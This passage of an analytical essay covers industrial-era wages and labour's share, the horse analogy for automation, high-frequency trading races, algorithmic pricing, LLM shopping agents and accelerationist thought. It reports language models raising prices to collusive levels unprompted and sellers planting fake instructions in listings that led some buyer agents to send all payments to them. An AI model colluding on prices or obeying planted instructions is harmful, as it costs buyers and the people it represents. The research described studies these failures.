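Nicholas Crafts compared several of these estimates. He also found that Allen's method gives a smaller rise in output per worker than Allen reported, and that Allen's preferred price index gives a larger rise in wages. The figures in the table come from Crafts (2020), *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*.

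| Estimate | Rise from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Allen reported it | 46% |
| Output per worker, as Crafts recalculated it | 39% |
| Real wages: Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages: Feinstein's earnings with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wages: Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages: Clark's later series | 46.5% |

Crafts's main objection concerns prices. Wages divided by the prices of what workers bought measure how well they lived, but calculating labour's share of income requires dividing wages by the prices of what the country produced. The two sets of prices moved differently because machines made cotton cloth much cheaper, but Britain exported a lot of it, and workers spent most of their money on food and rent.

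Between 1800 and 1840, wages rose by 34% relative to the price of British output, while output per worker rose by 26%, so labour's share of income rose from 55.8% to 59.2%. Measured against the prices workers paid, wages rose by only 16%, and the same calculation then gives a fall in labour's share to about 51%. Allen's figure for 1840 is 49%, so the choice of prices explains most of the difference between his figure and 59.2%.

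Allen had anticipated part of this objection. He also calculated labour's share in the prices of the time, which requires no price index, and found that it fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But as Crafts points out, Allen's later estimates, based on tables from the period of families and their incomes, put the share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. Profits grew from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but in Crafts's figures this growth came mostly at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 22% to 8.5%.

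Crafts probably has the better case on labour's share, but his figures also show that workers gained little. The purchasing power of their wages rose by only 11.6% between 1770 and 1820, and someone who worked from 1790 to 1830 would have seen average purchasing power rise by about 5%. ITIF, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of technology, calls the story of stagnant wages contested at best in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*. That criticism is stronger against the claim that labour's share fell sharply than against the claim that living standards improved slowly for decades.

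### Hours, health and childhood

Some of the extra income came from extra work. Humphries and Weisdorf divided annual pay by daily pay to estimate how many days people worked each year, and found that the number grew from under 150 in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. If a worker's annual income rises by 35% but her working year goes from 250 days to 300, her pay per day rises by only 12.5%. People may have chosen to work more to buy new goods, or they may have needed to because they had more children to feed. We would judge these cases differently by a capability standard, although the income is the same.

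Health got worse in the growing cities. An opinion article in UnHerd puts life expectancy at birth at 41.7 years in 1841. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that it was about 30 in the largest provincial cities, where sewage and crowding spread disease. UnHerd also reports that average heights fell to one of their lowest levels ever and that rich boys in 1790 were over 5 inches taller than poor ones. Most factories were built after 1790, so the later fall in heights is better evidence of harm from industrialisation than the gap between rich and poor boys.

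In the 1851 census, more than a third of boys aged 10 to 14 and about a fifth of girls that age had an occupation. In 1833, Parliament had banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, but the ban did not cover other industries.

Averages also hide what happened to particular trades. Handloom weavers gained at first from mechanised spinning, which gave them cheap yarn, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. As power looms spread, weavers' pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and their numbers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850, according to figures Crafts cites. Threshing machines took away many farm labourers' winter earnings and helped set off the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832.

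### What ended the pause

Allen argues that capital caught up with technology, whereas Crafts argues that technology itself had been slow to raise productivity. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. It added 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870, after engineers had developed more efficient high-pressure engines. If Crafts is right, wages grew slowly mainly because output per worker did too.

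Political explanations give more weight to workers' bargaining power. Unions became legal again in 1824 but gained secure legal protection only in 1871, and most working-class men could not vote until the reforms of 1867 and 1884. Allen's real wages were already growing by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, so the vote can't have started the recovery. It may have helped from 1860 to 1900, when real wages grew by 1.61% a year and output per worker by only 1.03%. Cheap American grain and emigration could also explain that difference, and Allen's model, which leaves out both, fits the data less well after 1860.

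Schooling came too late to end the pause in wage growth. Allen found little increase in literacy or schooling during the Industrial Revolution, and the gap in pay between occupations stayed constant, which suggests that employers' need for educated workers was not growing. Parliament created a national system of elementary schools only in 1870 and made attendance compulsory in 1880.

Public health measures improved survival more than they improved wages. A worker with higher pay could buy better food but not a sewer for her street. Disease spreading between households is a side effect that market prices don't reflect, so cities needed taxes and public works to deal with it. Parliament passed a weak Public Health Act in 1848 and a much stronger one in 1875.

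### Whether people were better off

Industrialisation was not a Pareto improvement, because it left handloom weavers worse off. It very probably passed the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the growth in total output could have paid for their losses. But Parliament rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808, and poor relief fell far short of replacing what they lost.

For the generation that lived through the pause, a utilitarian verdict depends heavily on health. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, 5% more income adds about 0.05 to a year's welfare, or 2 over forty years of work. A worker with an income of 10 has a welfare of 2.3 a year, so losing one year of life would cancel that gain. The exact figure depends on the income at which welfare is set to zero, but for many families who moved to the worst cities, the rise in wages was probably too small to make up for the danger. The verdict is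 worse by the standards of capability and control, because of long hours, child labour and the lack of a vote.

Crafts compares wages with what they would have been if the earlier economy had faced the same population growth, rather than with what earlier workers earned. Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate that the earlier economy could support without wages falling. He estimates that this growth would have cut real wages in that economy by about 25%, so he considers the actual rise of 11.6% a good result, a view he repeats in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021). The weakness of this baseline is that industrialisation may itself have encouraged earlier marriage and larger families. If so, the population would have grown more slowly without it, and wages might not have fallen so far.

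Their descendants did much better. By 1900 real wages had more than doubled since 1840, people lived longer, and nearly all children went to school. Any standard that compares people in 1900 with people in 1780 favours the later economy, at least on average. So does the total view, since Great Britain's population grew from about 10.5 million in 1801 to 37 million in 1901. A strict person-affecting view is less favourable, because most people alive in 1900 would never have been born without industrialisation, and so on that view their good fortune can't compensate for the harm to a weaver who lost his living in 1825.

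### Why workers recovered and horses did not

British workers remained necessary throughout industrialisation. Power looms replaced handloom weavers, but factories still needed people to run the looms, and the number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846. In Allen's model, accumulating capital eventually helps workers because machines are of little use without them. If machines could easily replace workers, the accumulation that ended the pause would instead make it worse by lowering labour's share. Machines that do workers' jobs also add to the supply of labour, as population growth does. Allen's simulation needed population growth to produce the pause, and firms can build machines much faster than people can raise children.

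The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. For most of the nineteenth century, new technology had increased the demand for them. Railways replaced horses on long journeys but brought more goods to stations for horses to haul the rest of the way. Trucks and tractors later did the remaining jobs more cheaply, though someone in 1900 could reasonably have expected machines to keep creating new work for horses. Gregory Clark, discussing the same decline in Britain, observed that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage would not have paid for the horse's feed.

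The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in 1983. Ricardo had come close to the same comparison in his chapter on machinery, where he imagined a farmer who could grow more by feeding horses with the food that supported fifty labourers. The farmer would gain and the labourers would lose, even if total output rose.

Unlike horses, people can learn new kinds of work, although this protects their wages only while machines can't do the new work more cheaply. People also buy things, and may go on paying for human-intrinsic goods, such as live concerts, whose value depends on a person having supplied them. And no owner decides whether people may have children, whereas a horse's owner could stop breeding horses or sell them for slaughter once they cost more to feed than they earned.

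The most important difference between people and horses here is probably that people can own property and vote. Someone who owns land or shares in the machines can live well without a wage, as the horses' owners did after buying tractors. Someone who has only her labour to sell is much closer to the horse's position, unless the law gives her a claim on what the machines produce. British workers won such claims while employers still needed their work and could lose money from a strike. We can't tell from the British case whether people could win or keep such claims after employers stopped needing their work.

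## Markets where software already sets prices and trades

In some markets, software now decides what to buy, what to sell and how much to charge, decisions that people still made when machines took over much of the work in industrial Britain. Trading programs buy and sell shares within millionths of a second, pricing programs set prices at online shops and petrol stations, and researchers have recently let AI agents haggle with each other on people's behalf. These markets give some evidence of how ordinary buyers and savers fare when software trades with software, though none of them is an autonomous economy.

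### The race for speed in share trading

In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial trades. Trading in the main markets is now almost entirely electronic, and investors gained from the change. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) report in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* that electronic trading clearly lowered the cost of trading overall. Most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over millionths of a second.

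Part of the cost of trading is the spread, the gap between the price investors pay for a share and the lower price they get for selling one. Market makers, the traders who post both prices and offer to trade at them, earn the spread. Suppose a market maker offers to sell a share at £10.00. Then the price of a closely related asset jumps, showing all traders that the share is now worth £10.05. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while nine rivals try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if all ten traders are equally fast, the market maker has only a one in ten chance of cancelling first. Otherwise it loses 5 pence to the first rival to buy. To cover such losses, it charges everyone a wider spread.

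Economists call this latency arbitrage. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the design of exchanges for it. However fast firms become, the fastest still gets the profit, so each has a reason to pay to be slightly faster than the rest. Firms have paid for microwave links between financial centres, fibre-optic cables under the oceans, and space on the rooftops of exchanges. Someone who will hold a share for years gains almost nothing when its price reacts a few microseconds sooner.

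They proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, held perhaps every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect all the orders that arrived in each interval and set a single price for them. In the example, the nine rivals would have to outbid each other, which would push the price up to about £10.05 and remove the profit from being first. The market maker would also usually have time to cancel.

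For years nobody knew how much latency arbitrage cost, because ordinary market data leave out failed orders, and therefore the losers of each race. Aquilina and colleagues obtained all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other about the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race whenever two or more participants tried to act on the same share at the same price at almost the same moment and only some succeeded.

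Firms raced each other over shares in each of the 100 largest companies an average of 537 times a day, about once a minute, and these races made up 22% of trading volume. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The average race was worth only about £2, and six firms won 82% of them.

The races cost investors about half a basis point, or 0.005%, of the value they traded. If a pension fund buys £10,000 of shares for a saver, she loses about 50 pence. But the average spread was only slightly over 3 basis points, so eliminating the races would reduce that cost of trading by about 17%. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate from London to stock markets worldwide and estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. They think ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about this.

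Savers are better off than when people handled the orders, because they pay less to trade, but they pay slightly more than they would on an electronic exchange that held frequent auctions. The difference goes to a few trading firms and to the businesses that sell them faster trading technology. The $5 billion is the amount firms compete for, not the amount wasted, although firms in such contests tend to spend much of what they could win on trying to win it. A saver who loses 50 pence has hardly any reason to object to the present design, while the firms that earn billions from it have a strong reason to defend it.

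### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Pricing software can make large errors that benefit no one. In 2011 a researcher looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Readers could still buy used copies from $35.54, but the two new ones started at $1,730,045.91, according to *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* by his colleague Eisen (2011). One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reports. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, so they rose more than tenfold in ten rounds. The price reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when one of the sellers noticed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). Eisen guessed that the more expensive seller did not own a copy and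 planned to buy its rival's if an order came in.

Those two programs followed fixed rules. Programs that learn from experience can make money for sellers by keeping prices above the competitive level, without anyone having designed them to do so. Economists call this algorithmic collusion.

The best-known demonstration is a set of simulations that Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates its estimates from the results. Given enough time to learn, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. If one cut its price, the other charged low prices for several periods and then gradually raised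 its price again.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested language models in the same simulated market. Two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make, and buyers may choose either product or neither. One can use the study's demand formula to calculate what happens each period if the firms compete, or if a monopolist sets both prices to maximise joint profit. Consumer surplus in the table is the value of the products to buyers minus what they pay.

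| | Competition | Monopoly prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Units sold | 94 | 73 |
| Joint profit of the two firms | 44.6 | 67.5 |
| Consumer surplus | 71.5 | 32.7 |

When prices rise from the competitive level to the monopoly level, the firms gain 22.9 and the buyers lose 38.8, so the change fails the Kaldor-Hicks test. Most of the buyers' loss goes to the firms, and the rest is lost to everyone because some people stop buying a product that is worth more to them than it costs to make.

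Each firm is tempted to undercut the other. When both charge 1.92, each earns about 34 a period. If one cuts its price to 1.60, it earns about 41 that period. But if the other retaliates and both end up at the competitive price, each earns only about 22 a period. The firm that undercut loses more in one period at that price than it gained, so a firm that expects retaliation will keep its price high. Human cartels rely on the same threat, but competition law mostly targets them through the agreements their members make, and the programs never made one.

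Critics doubted that real shops would behave much like the simulations, because Q-learning programs need long and expensive training and competitors can easily exploit them once they are in use. Language models avoid both problems because they are already trained and can handle many different situations.

In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set each firm's price over 300 periods. They instructed it in plain language to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or revealing that the competitor was also a program. Each period, the model received past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself in the previous period. Across 42 runs in December 2023 and January 2024, prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

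How much prices rose depended on small differences in the models' instructions. One version repeated that profit was the primary goal, while the other noted that charging less than a competitor usually brings more sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were considerably higher with the first, and the firms' profits came close to the monopoly level. The models given the first version already had the information about lower prices and sales, and gave it when asked. A regulator would have had trouble telling from the instructions which version was worse for buyers.

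The cause may be that the models were trying to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's stated reasons don't always explain its behaviour, so the researchers reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices, so the notes influenced what it charged.

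The main experiment is limited as evidence about real markets because it has only two sellers, allows no new firms to enter, and uses GPT-4, which is now an old model. But Fish and colleagues found similar results when they added random noise to the market, made demand unequal, let the firms use different pricing programs, and replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Learning programs can also collude in ways other than setting high prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models divided a market by specialising in different goods, without communicating directly. It also notes that collusion between Q-learning programs depends on the timing of price changes and on what each firm can observe, so a platform's rules might make collusion harder.

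Field evidence is more limited but points in the same direction. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations as pricing software spread. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both adopted it. This suggests that the software weakened competition, since software that merely helped a station understand its customers should have helped a lone adopter too. The researchers could not observe which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Other research that Fish and colleagues cite found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, although firms whose markups were already growing may have been more likely to adopt it.

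Whether buyers lose overall therefore depends on how much competition remains. Automated pricing can also help them, for example by passing on cost reductions sooner. When it raises prices, money moves from buyers to the firms' owners, who are richer on average, so a utilitarian would consider the increase even worse than it appears in the table. Buyers may not notice the loss, because they never see the lower price that competition would have produced.

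Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, and regulators have begun to respond. In 2026, Daniel Glad, an official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, warned companies that saying "the model did it" does not count as compliance.

### AI agents that buy and bargain

If sellers use software to raise prices, buyers could use software to look for better deals. An AI agent can question dozens of shops in the time a person takes to call one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works in a simulated market built at Microsoft, with invented customers, businesses and prices. In the larger version, 100 agents represented customers who wanted a meal or a contractor, and 300 represented businesses.

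Each customer wanted certain items and one or two features, such as parking. An order that met all these requirements was worth twice the items' average price to the customer, and any other order was worth nothing. If the items cost $20 on average, an agent that met every requirement for $18 left its customer $22 better off, but an agent that paid $18 at a restaurant without the parking she wanted left her $18 worse off.

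When the market gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search engine, the leading companies' models did worse, but they still did better than a buyer who knew the prices and menus and picked the cheapest option without checking for features like parking. So agents can help buyers by asking questions that people might not bother to ask.

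Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced total consumer welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to reason very little, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and almost never choosing the third. This typically made being first 10 to 30 times as valuable as being third.

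This gives businesses, like share traders, an incentive to spend money on speed rather than on what they sell. The remedy could also be similar, with a marketplace holding all offers for a minute and then showing them to the buyer's agent together. This would help only if the agent compared them properly.

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat by putting fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors, and text that looked like an instruction to the buyer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4o and two small open models were far easier to fool, and the fake instructions often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business. So how well customers did depended on which model represented them.

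The agents in this market shared their customers' goals and harmed them only by mistake. The efficiency theorem for economies with AI participants refers to a gap between a delegate's choices and its principal's interests, and here that gap came from lack of skill. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may narrow it. But sellers can also learn, and *Institutional AI* summarises work by Affonso (2026) in which sellers and platforms, without any agreement, learned strategies that together exploited shopping agents' biases at the customers' expense.

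Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried similar arrangements with real goods. In Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. It lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into discounts, so the customers gained at the owner's expense. In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude models represent both buyers and sellers. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and received $100 each to spend. Their agents then bargained for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

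The same agents also traded in three parallel markets whose deals were never carried out. In two of these, each person was equally likely to get Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither the participants nor their trading partners knew who had which model.

People represented by the stronger agent, Opus, completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost its user, whether buyer or seller, roughly an eighth of the price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference, so firmer instructions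 did not make up for a weaker model.

The price gaps are probably real, but their size is less certain. Items went to different agents at random, but the agents chose which deals to pursue, and Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The volunteers were all Anthropic employees trading with colleagues, so strangers with more at stake might have bargained harder.

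People with the weaker agent, Haiku, hardly noticed their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This split is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because in a group this small even 19 to 9 could easily have been chance. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence, and they were similar because someone who sells a bicycle for $38 has no way of knowing that a better agent would have got $65.

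Even people with Haiku probably did better than if they had not traded. Many employees would never have got round to selling their old belongings, and 46% of those surveyed said they would pay for such a service. But compared with a market where everyone had the same agent, some money moved from people with weaker agents to people with stronger ones. These losses could add up over many purchases, especially if richer people could afford better agents and so got better prices. Competition between companies that sell agents might not prevent this, because customers who don't notice that their agent is weak have no reason to replace it.

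### What customers, owners and regulators still do

People limited the harm in several of these markets. A bookseller noticed a price of over $23 million and stepped in. Aquilina and colleagues could count the losers of trading races because Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had used its legal powers to demand the exchange's records. When a harm is too small or well hidden for customers to notice, such powers may be the only way to find it.

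Human customers also limit how high prices can go. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, if both firms charged more than 1.92, they would lose so many buyers that their joint profit would fall. Even perfect collusion therefore leaves buyers with some surplus. Firms that sell only to other firms run by machines would not have this reason to keep prices within people's reach. The profits in all these markets also go to human owners, whom governments can tax.

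The evidence concerns how software divides gains among people who still have money to spend and laws to protect them. It gives some reason to expect that automated trade can make buyers and savers better off, as electronic share trading did, if someone checks that competition survives. We can't infer from it how people would fare once companies no longer needed them as customers.

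## Nick Land, effective accelerationism and the case for speed

Accelerationists believe that technological and capitalist change should go faster, or that nobody can stop it, but they disagree about who would benefit. The British philosopher Nick Land expects the process to leave humanity behind and welcomes it anyway. The founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, want intelligence to spread through the universe and do not mind whether it is human. The American investor Marc Andreessen thinks faster growth will make ordinary people richer and healthier. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two, but they are easy to confuse because Andreessen has praised both Land and e/acc.

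### Land's feedback loop

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, where in the 1990s he co-founded a group that mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction and rave culture, as Sobchak (2025) recounts in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*. He took his central idea from cybernetics, the study of systems that respond to their own output. A thermostat works by negative feedback, turning the heating off when the room gets too warm so that the temperature stays near a fixed point. In positive feedback, a change produces more of the same change, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the noise grows into a howl.

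Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, describes modern history as positive feedback between commerce and industry. Firms sell goods and spend the profits on better machines, which lower costs and open new markets. This brings in more profit to spend on still better machines. As the loop tightens, it depends less on anything outside itself.

Competition keeps the loop running. The philosopher Vincent Lê explains why in an interview with Land, who agrees with most of his argument (Lê, *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*). A producer who spends her profits on herself falls behind a rival who reinvests, so producers have to reinvest most of what they earn. They first used machines to make things people wanted, but improving the machines becomes the goal. Competition also tests the improvements, because better technology lowers costs and raises profits.

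Land's claim that capital and artificial intelligence are one process builds on the same loop. A market tries out many technologies, keeps the profitable ones and uses the proceeds to try more, so it already resembles a learning machine, and the machines it produces get better at learning. Land calls the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space" (quoted in Shaviro, *No Speed Limit*, 2015). This is science fiction if taken literally, but a more modest reading is that a process that rewards intelligence at every stage will look in hindsight as if it had been heading for AI all along.

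Even the modest reading overstates how self-sufficient the loop is. In *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, Tuomas (2022) traces Land's idea of capital as an intelligence alien to humanity and doubts that capital has become independent of people. Share traders' race for speed is a small loop of this kind, yet a regulator could end it by requiring auctions.

Land found the idea of accelerating the market in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. They used the term "deterritorialization" for the way markets dissolve ties of place, family and custom. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market, and Deleuze and Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should instead push the market's movement further. They also thought capitalism keeps restoring what it dissolves, including states and families. Shaviro objects that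 Land ignores this half of their account. Land told Lê that he doesn't care what Deleuze and Guattari wanted and that they have no authority over him.

### What Land predicts, and what he does not promise

Land does not measure success by human welfare. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," he writes of the loop, adding that it grows only in order to grow. His early writings were frank about the harm to people. According to Wark's *On Nick Land* (2017), he compared the labour market to a meat grinder. Wark concludes that in this version of accelerationism, capital is the only agent and it accelerates extinction. In 1994 Land wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", as d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*.

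Land complained to Lê that politicians treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs, and spend the eggs on other projects instead of reinvesting them. By any standard based on human welfare, the wealth capitalism produces is the reason for keeping it. On Land's view, pensions, hospitals and most of what people buy for pleasure would count as losses, because the money spent on them is not reinvested.

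Land predicts the process and welcomes it, but he does not promise that people will benefit. Lê says in *The No-Human Future* that accelerationists who expect technology to bring humanity close to paradise are wrong. Land told Sobchak in a 2025 interview that "the acceleration isn't progress" and refused to call himself an optimist or a pessimist. He thinks people can move with the process but cannot control it. Evidence about whether people can stop the process bears on his view, but evidence about wages or life expectancy can't refute it, because he never claimed that either would rise.

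He is less consistent on that question than his reputation suggests. He told Lê that capitalism is an anomaly, that human societies generally exist to fend it off, and that China was extremely good at doing so until foreign powers humiliated it. He says capitalism started in northern Italy because the city states could not agree on anything. A military engineer could take his inventions from one city to another, and a city that refused them risked defeat by one that accepted them. This argument implies that governments could slow the process down if they were able to agree. Land treats attempts to make AI safe and attempts to restrain capitalism as nearly the same project, and he has feared that the attempts at restraint were succeeding.

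He also says that, seen from outside time, capitalism has already won. He compares this puzzle to the Calvinists' problem of reconciling free choice with predestination, which he concedes they never solved. For anyone who doesn't share his belief, the claim is an ordinary forecast that capitalism will win. Rivalry between states and firms makes that forecast plausible, but his own examples show that it is not certain.

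### E/acc and the physics of dissipation

In May 2022 someone using the name Beff Jezos introduced effective accelerationism on Twitter, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and worries about AI risk. Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, were among those who adopted it. The fullest statement of the theory is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points from Jezos's newsletter.

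It starts from the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who studied how matter behaves when something keeps supplying it with energy. England built on a relation that Gavin Crooks proved in 1999. For a detailed sequence of molecular steps in surroundings at a fixed temperature,

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

where Q is the heat the steps release, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If the steps release heat equal to 10kT, the sequence is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. Changes that release a lot of heat are therefore hard to undo. England suggested that matter driven by sunlight or chemical fuel may collect such changes and drift into forms that are unusually good at absorbing energy from that source. He called this dissipative adaptation, and thought it might help explain how life began.

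*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* takes the idea much further. It argues that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more usable energy. Living things do this by copying themselves, and intelligence helps them find resources faster. In this view, companies and states are larger organisms made of many people. Capitalism directs resources to whichever of them are useful to civilisation as a whole, so it is itself a form of intelligence.

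E/acc's founders base their case for free markets on a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that average fitness rises faster in a population whose members differ more. Suppose half of an economy's capital belongs to firms that do not grow and half to firms that grow by 20% a year, so average growth is 10%. After a year the faster firms own about 54.5% of the capital, and average growth rises to 10.9%. With rates of −20% and 40%, the average would also start at 10% but rise to 18.2%. The founders conclude that regulators who make firms more alike slow this improvement. Much like Hayek, they add that officials never have enough information to steer an economy. Shaviro replies that large companies already plan on a massive scale, so the choice is over who does the planning and whom they answer to.

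Physicists can easily object to the first step. Crooks's relation compares a process with its reversal, not with other processes. When England compared two possible outcomes, which was more likely also depended on how much energy each contained and how easily the system could reach it. A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen would release a lot of heat by turning into water, yet it can sit in a bottle for years if nothing ignites it. Releasing energy is also different from being intelligent, since a forest fire releases energy much faster than a living forest does.

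### From what happens to what ought to happen

Up to this point the argument only describes what tends to happen. It becomes advice when *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* lists helping the process accelerate and following the "will of the universe" among the movement's goals. Even if the physics were right, no physical law would imply that people should pursue these goals. A reader's comment under the post imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, made the general point in 1893, when he argued that people make moral progress by resisting the process that produced them.

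If the universe favoured greater civilisations as strongly as e/acc's founders say, those civilisations would hardly need a movement to help them.

The best reply for effective accelerationists is that they already value life and intelligence, which the post calls a very special state of matter. They use physics only to work out how to preserve it, not to derive their values. This position is coherent, but the moral claim then needs its own defence, which can't come from thermodynamics.

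Fisher's theorem has the same gap between fitness and value, because "fitness" there means only the rate of growth. Take two groups of firms with equal capital, all earning 20% a year. One group reinvests everything, while the other reinvests half and pays half to people. After fifty years the first has grown about 9,100-fold and the second about 117-fold, and people's share of total income has fallen from 25% to 0.6%. Selection has worked as the theorem describes. An accelerationist could fairly point out that people's income is also 117 times higher. If everything they need is cheap to make, they are much better off, but they may not be if they have to bid for land against the first group.

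E/acc's founders blur the distinction when they use the word "utility" in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Economists use it to mean how well off someone is, but in the *Notes* it mostly means whatever helps an organism, a company or a civilisation to maintain itself and grow. A rise in this kind of utility need not benefit anyone.

The post does answer one version of this worry, which is that the universe could fill with what philosophers call zombies, beings that act as if they were conscious but experience nothing. If welfare requires experience, a universe of intelligent zombie machines would contain no welfare. E/acc's founders don't fear this because they think that consciousness emerges once intelligence passes some threshold, and that conscious machines would outcompete zombies. They give no evidence for either claim, and whether competition favours consciousness is an open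 question. If experience used energy without improving performance, their own theory would predict that it would disappear.

They are also indifferent to what the successors are made of. The post declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and compares attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the Earth. On the total view, a galaxy of happy machines could be enormously better than anything humans will achieve alone. On a person-affecting view, creating those machines adds no value, so it would not make up for the loss of anyone now alive whom they displaced. The New Atlantis reports that elsewhere Jezos and his co-founder, who goes by Bayeslord, have repeatedly said they support work to align AI with human welfare, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that gives human welfare no special weight.

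### Andreessen's promise to ordinary people

Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) names Land, Jezos and Bayeslord among its "patron saints". Andreessen also borrows Land's picture of technology and capital as a single machine, but he reverses Land's conclusion by claiming that the machine works for people.

His argument concerns welfare and is mostly conventional economics. Populations stop growing and natural resources run short, so only technology can keep raising output per person. Markets reward people who find better ways to serve others, so productivity rises, prices fall and wages go up. Poverty and disease recede because people can afford food and medicine and inventors produce better medicine. On this view, anyone who slows AI down also delays cures, and people die as a result.

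Historical evidence supports this claim. By the World Bank's measure, the share of people in extreme poverty fell from more than a third in 1990 to about a tenth in 2019, mainly because of growth in Asia. Industrialization also made British workers better off in the long run, but their gains came slowly, and at a time when employers still needed them.

Andreessen argues that free markets will guarantee high employment however good machines become. The manifesto relies on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which explains why a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one. Her time is scarce, and she can't see patients while she is typing. By the same reasoning, Andreessen expects employers to keep needing workers.

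The principle shows only that there is some wage at which hiring a person is worthwhile. That wage may not buy enough to live on, as Gregory Clark observed about horses. The principle also depends on the surgeon being scarce. If she could copy herself for less than the secretary's salary, she would have no reason to hire him. Restrepo's model of full automation caps wages for the same reason.

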